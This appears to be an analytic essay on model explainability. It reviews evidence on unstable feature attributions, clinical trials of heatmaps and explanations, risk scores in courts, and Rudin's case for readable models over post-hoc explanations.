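The survey concerns importance over a whole dataset. Caraker and colleagues argue that explanations of single predictions are at least as unstable on average, because averaging over many people smooths out random variation. This is a good reason to expect more noise in a single attribution, but its ranking of features isn't necessarily less stable. Suppose salary clearly matters more than bonus for half of a bank's applicants and clearly less for the other half. The two are then nearly tied over the whole dataset, so a little noise can reverse their order there, even though each applicant's own ranking stays the same.

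The argument behind the theorem does carry over. If two models rank the reasons for one applicant's refusal differently, no single list can be faithful to both. Researchers have to measure how often this happens, and the evidence so far is limited. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, including salary, bonus and overtime, and three unrelated features. They then trained 25 models. The top reason differed between models for 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants.

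A simulation with five overlapping measures of income makes this result likely. In the paper's opening example, income and debt-to-income ratio could each be the top factor in a lender's models about half the time. But when the researchers simulated those two features with a correlation of 0.99, the features swapped places in only 8% of cases.

*Signal or noise?* compared attribution maps from networks that classify electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Networks that differed only in their random seeds were all accurate, but their maps had an average correlation of 0.52. The correlation was only 0.57 even for recognising a normal rhythm, a simple task that should depend on only a few parts of the recording. The paper relates this to implementation invariance, but that axiom applies only to models whose scores match on every input, and the scores of two accurate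 networks may differ. The maps may differ because the networks rely on different parts of the recording, because the attribution method is inaccurate, or both.

Even from a stable map, a cardiologist could not tell what change in the recording would alter the score. If the map highlights the T wave, a bump that follows each heartbeat, the network could be responding to the wave's height, shape or timing.

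### What a "main reason" is worth

When a lender tells a borrower that income was the main reason for a refusal, that may be true of the model that made the decision, even if retraining the model would have made debt the main reason. US law requires lenders to disclose the factors they actually scored, so a notice based on the average of 25 models could be less accurate if it named a factor that the deployed model ignored.

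A regulator may want to know whether a lender's model relies more on postcode, which can stand in for race, or on income. Two regulators who examine the same deployed model with an exact method and the same settings will get the same answer, so Caraker and colleagues overstate the problem when they call an audit for discrimination a coin flip. But if postcode and income are correlated and about equally useful, retraining could reverse the answer, so a regulator would be wrong to assume that it still holds after the lender's next update.

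The borrower would be wrong to treat the main reason as advice, or as a finding about what makes people default. Similarly, a defendant who learns that age contributed most to a risk score still doesn't know whether being a year older would have lowered the score, or whether age at first arrest would have contributed most in an equally accurate model. The first question is easy to answer by changing the age and running the program again. Answering the second requires other models, which only the developer can train.

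## Whether attributions improve decisions, and the case for models that need none

A faithful attribution helps a patient or a defendant only if it leads someone to make a better decision. Most experiments on this come from medicine, and one of them used a fault that was unusually easy for clinicians to find.

### Heatmaps that showed the fault

In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician read nine cases with chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The first two cases came without AI, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Jabbour's team randomly assigned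 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the model's predictions, while the other 231 saw the predictions alone.

Three of the six AI cases used a reasonably accurate model, and the other three used a deliberately biased one. One biased model rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, that model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

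Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. These are the changes from that figure, in percentage points:

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

A fall of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake in every nine assessments. Heatmaps seemed to recover roughly 2 of those points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a modest benefit can't be ruled out. Even a 7.2-point gain would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were with no AI.

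Errors in the attribution method are unlikely to be the cause. The researchers had trained the model to predict age and then presented it as a predictor of pneumonia, and the heatmaps highlighted signs of age. This is the case in the earlier table where the map is faithful to a faulty model and the reader is supposed to find the fault. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered the explanations obvious and had expected participants to notice them.

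Some clinicians may not have known what a highlighted collarbone implied. Others may have thought the heatmap was wrong and trusted the prediction, which would be reasonable if they knew how often heatmaps highlight things a model ignores. The trial doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It was also an online survey of a fairly young group, and other clinicians might understand heatmaps better.

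### More trust, but little more accuracy

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals assessed explanations of image models. Attribution was the most common kind of explanation, appearing in 37 studies. Of the 33 studies that measured trust or confidence, 24 reported an increase. Of the 34 that measured decisions, 23 reported better diagnoses.

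That second count overstates the benefit of explanations, because some of the studies compared clinicians who had both a prediction and an explanation with clinicians who had neither. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans three times. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% once SmoothGrad maps were added. The review counts this as a positive result, but the prediction accounts for 5.2 points of the 6-point gain, and the other 0.8 could be due to chance. When the maps led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

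Other relatively careful studies were no more encouraging. Twenty-eight clinicians diagnosing breast cancer did worse when they saw maps of the tumour's location than when they saw only the simplest form of the AI's advice. In an emergency department, 45 physicians saw predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps during routine work and didn't change their diagnoses. That result is weak evidence about heatmaps in particular, since the physicians apparently disregarded the predictions as well.

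In a study of 92 radiologists who made 2,760 decisions, heatmaps didn't reduce their reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical ratings of the image's features. The researchers designed these explanations by hand, so a better attribution method would not have helped.

There are exceptions. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better with explanations based on features of the case than with explanations based on typical examples. The experiment compared only these two formats, so it doesn't show that either is better than no explanation. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* includes a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

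*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* reports that confidence moved further in the direction a doctor would want among participants who saw explanations. After a wrong prediction of a genetic syndrome, their confidence fell by an average of 0.154, compared with 0.056 among those who didn't see explanations. After a correct prediction, it rose by 0.409, compared with 0.296. The standard errors were large, however, so a bigger study could easily produce a different result.

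Ud Din and colleagues found the most consistent benefits for explanations that make the clinician compare alternatives, such as similar past cases or evidence for and against a diagnosis. Only 11 of the 51 studies used such explanations, and several were small. Still, weighing two possibilities plausibly takes more thought than looking at a coloured patch.

### Explanations that persuade

Hospitals could make decisions worse by choosing whichever explanation clinicians like best. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), clinicians accepted a system's advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with SHAP values or no explanation. But a plausible explanation can also make clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

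*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured both effects in 46 physicians. The explanations were citations instead of attributions, but like attributions, they gave the reader apparent grounds for the answer.

| | Answer had no supporting citation | Answer had one |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and adopted the correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right and resisted the incorrect advice | 92% | 35% |

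The models' help still raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, because good advice helped more than bad advice hurt. The table groups answers by whether they had a citation, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Even so, a physician who treats a citation as a sign of quality loses most of the protection that their own judgement gives against bad advice.

Knowledge of the subject seems to help people use an AI's explanations. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on skin conditions. When the AI was wrong, its answer alone reduced lay people's accuracy by 14.6%, and its answer with an explanation written by a language model reduced it by 21.1%, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).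 MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that lay people found the explanations more convincing when they were vague.

The physicians improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and 17.7% with the written explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. But with the explanation, their confidence more closely matched their accuracy, which can help a doctor decide when to ask a colleague. A borrower reading a list of reasons for a refusal is more like the lay participants, though the borrower knows whether the entries in the file are true.

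In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose even though the explanation had not made them more accurate. They had learned at the start that the AI's usual accuracy was about 76%, so they would probably have done better by accepting every answer.

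### Courts have mostly tested scores without explanations

Research on judges has not yet compared explanations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review studies of judges who were given risk scores. The first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score for pretrial release decisions. Judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time, but their error rates for reoffending didn't differ significantly from those of the control group.

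Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to a risk score at sentencing but departed from its recommendations in systematic ways. The score did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. According to interviews in *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored a similar tool, and some called it "useless".

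Lawyers can be just as reluctant. Megan Stevenson and four co-authors gave public defenders software that predicted sentences more accurately than the defenders could. The defenders had said they were interested, but *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* (Abrams, Collopy and colleagues, 2026) reports that they used it too little for anyone to measure its effect on sentencing. One reason was habit, and another was that some defenders distrusted a program that lacked information they had.

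Attribution might help with that second reason, because a defender who knew which facts the prediction already counted could adjust it for the others. There is some evidence that this kind of adjustment separates good overrides from bad ones. In a study of 62 judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, the judges who improved on an algorithm's recommendations were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

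None of these experiments tested whether attributions lead to better overrides. But their results suggest that indifference is an earlier obstacle, because a lawyer who never opens the program won't see its explanations.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers who reconstructed part of COMPAS, thinks that better explanations are the wrong goal. Rudin made the case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). A black box here is a model that is secret or too complicated for anyone to follow. The core of the argument goes like this:

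1. An explanation that matched the black box in every case would compute the same thing as the black box.
2. If people could also read that explanation, they could use it as the model and discard the black box.
3. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore differ from it somewhere.
4. A person reading the explanation of one case usually can't tell whether it is one of the cases where the two differ.
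5. Where a mistake could cost someone their liberty or health, people should use a model that they can read as it stands, if one is accurate enough.

This applies to explanations that imitate a model, such as ProPublica's regression for COMPAS, which probably got the effect of age wrong. It applies less well to attribution, because an exact Shapley value isn't meant to reproduce the model and can be true of it while leaving most of it out. So the third step shows that an attribution is incomplete, but not that it is false.

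A correct attribution can still be too incomplete for some purposes. In the earlier savings example, it didn't show whether saving more would help. A bank with a readable model could show the applicant the whole curve for savings, which would answer that question.

### Points and curves

The simplest readable models are point scores, which a clerk can calculate by hand. One such score, the PSA, has nine factors. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, its designers appear to have estimated the factors' weights with logistic regression, expressed each weight as an odds ratio, and rounded it to a whole number. A factor that triples the odds of a new offence would then be worth 3 points.

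Rounding in this way loses some information. In the regression, a person with two factors that each triple the odds has nine times the odds of someone with neither. That person's points add up to only 6, the same as for someone with one factor that multiplies the odds by six. But anyone with the list of points can see this flaw, and a defendant's lawyer could raise it in court.

Additive models like the one Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia are more flexible. They replace each fixed number of points with a curve, so risk can rise slowly up to a certain age and quickly after it. A doctor who finds a dangerous pattern, such as the one for asthma, can change it.

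A doctor can understand any one of the pneumonia model's 56 terms, but probably can't keep them all in mind while treating a patient.

### What readable models cost in accuracy

For tables of meaningful features, simple models often lose little accuracy. A model using two features predicted reoffending nearly as well as COMPAS, and the additive pneumonia model was slightly more accurate than a random forest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the evidence as mixed on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. They suggest that complicated models gain most from data with many dimensions and non-linear patterns, while a criminal risk score uses a handful of facts such as age, record and employment.

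Most risk tools now used in criminal justice are simple statistical scores. The review identifies only one advanced machine-learning system in use, a random forest at Pennsylvania's parole board. COMPAS seems to be close to a linear formula. The main obstacle to understanding a score may therefore be trade secrecy, and a company could disclose its formula without losing any accuracy.

Kleinberg and colleagues found in a simulation that a model made of many decision trees could reduce crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, if it replaced judges' decisions about pretrial release. This comparison with judges doesn't show that the model needs to be complicated. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk, so a point score might have achieved much of the same gain just by being consistent.

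Claims that interpretability does not reduce performance need to be checked for how they define "interpretable." *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features* cites Rudin's argument and concludes that interpretability need not reduce performance. Yet it uses SHAP to explain its model's predictions, the practice Rudin wants to replace.

Point scores work poorly for images. A point score for an X-ray would assign points to each pixel, but the brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself. If the patient stood slightly to the left, every pixel would show a different part of the body. A doctor could read a list of 10,000 pixel weights but would learn nothing useful from it, and the score would detect pneumonia poorly. Text has a similar problem, because "no" in front of "chest pain" reverses its meaning.

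Using a model simple enough to need no attributions now also means giving up more accuracy. Microsoft's diagnostic system did far better than physicians on very hard cases, and nobody has a point score that can choose the next question to ask a patient.

One compromise is to have a network measure things that a doctor recognises, such as the size of the heart, and feed those measurements into a readable score. The network would still be a black box, but a radiologist could check its measurements against the image. Ud Din and colleagues review some explanations of this kind. In a study, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in about three-quarters of cases. Those ratings don't show that diagnoses improved. A score built only on named measurements would also miss any sign of disease that its designers hadn't thought to include.

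### Readable models can mislead too

A readable model needs no attribution method, which removes one possible source of error, though its reader can still have mistaken expectations. The two-sensor model F = x₁ − x₂, which subtracts the heartbeat from a brain signal, is about as readable as a model can be, but a neurologist could still conclude that the heart sensor measures something about the brain.

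Correlated features cause a similar problem. In the example of the court file that lists convictions twice, a readable score would show the defendant exactly which entry it used, which an average over many models can't do. But it wouldn't show a criminologist which entry matters, because an equally accurate score could use the other one.

Repairs can fail for the same reason. Suppose a hospital deletes asthma from its pneumonia model and retrains it. If the records also include inhaler use, the model could learn the same dangerous pattern from that feature, and a doctor looking for the word "asthma" would no longer find the pattern.

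People may also miss a fault that is visible. Jabbour's participants missed one that the researchers thought was obvious. A curve may be easier to understand than a heatmap, and the developers of the pneumonia models did spot the asthma rule, but they were looking for such faults and had time to think.

### Testing before explaining

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors should put tested accuracy ahead of explanations, as they already do in many cases. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it was effective. On this view, refusing an accurate diagnostic model because it lacks an explanation could harm patients by holding the model to a standard that ordinary treatments don't meet.

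The biased-model trial supports London to some extent, because explanations failed to protect patients there and testing the model beforehand would have caught the fault. Jabbour herself called for careful validation before hospitals use a model. But the asthma rule would have passed any test on past patients, so London's position is convincing only if the test resembles a drug trial, in which the model guides care and researchers follow what happens to the patients.

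Babic and Cohen (2023) argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* that a legally required explanation should help people decide what to do next, reveal the actual reasons for a decision, and support judgements of blame. They think after-the-fact explanations often do none of these, and they call the algorithms "insincere-by-design", because several different explanations can fit the same prediction and the method produces them only after the decision is made.

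The disagreements among attribution methods support the point about several explanations, and the savings example supports the one about deciding what to do. The charge of insincerity is too broad. It applies to a method that fits a second, simpler model, which had no part in the decision, but not to a bank that corrects an applicant's income, runs its real model again and reports the new score.

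Babic and Cohen accept that readable models are sometimes less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere. They would rather institutions acknowledge the loss of accuracy than pretend that an explanation removes it.

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, see more use for explanation methods, for example in contesting a prediction or checking compliance with regulations. They agree that these methods describe a model but don't justify it. A feature has a large weight because it improved accuracy in training, and the people who chose the data and goals for that training should have to answer for those choices.

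### What a court or a hospital would have to do

A court that accepted Rudin's argument would use a score whose points the defendant could add up. Rudin proposes not deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well, so a company with a secret formula would at least have to show that a published one performs worse. Under Babic and Cohen's position, the court would use much the same score and also couldn't accept a list of attributions as the reasons for a sentence. McDermid and colleagues' position would require someone to explain why the formula includes joblessness at all.

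London's argument is harder to apply in court. A patient cured by a drug has little to complain about if nobody knows why it worked, but a prisoner has a claim to reasons even when the prediction is accurate. Courts also can't test a score as thoroughly as hospitals can test a drug, because nobody can observe whether a prisoner would have reoffended if released.

Under Rudin's approach, a hospital working with patient records would use an additive model and have a group of doctors review its curves before anyone relied on it. The doctors would need to ask whether each curve reflects the disease or the care that past patients received.

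With X-rays, the hospital may have to choose between accuracy and transparency. London's approach would let it use an opaque network, with or without heatmaps, after a trial had shown that patients did well. Babic and Cohen would require it to decide openly whether the extra accuracy was worth the opacity, and they wouldn't accept a heatmap as proof that doctors understood the diagnosis. McDermid and colleagues would have the developer account for the training data, including why pneumonia was far more common in one hospital's images than in another's.
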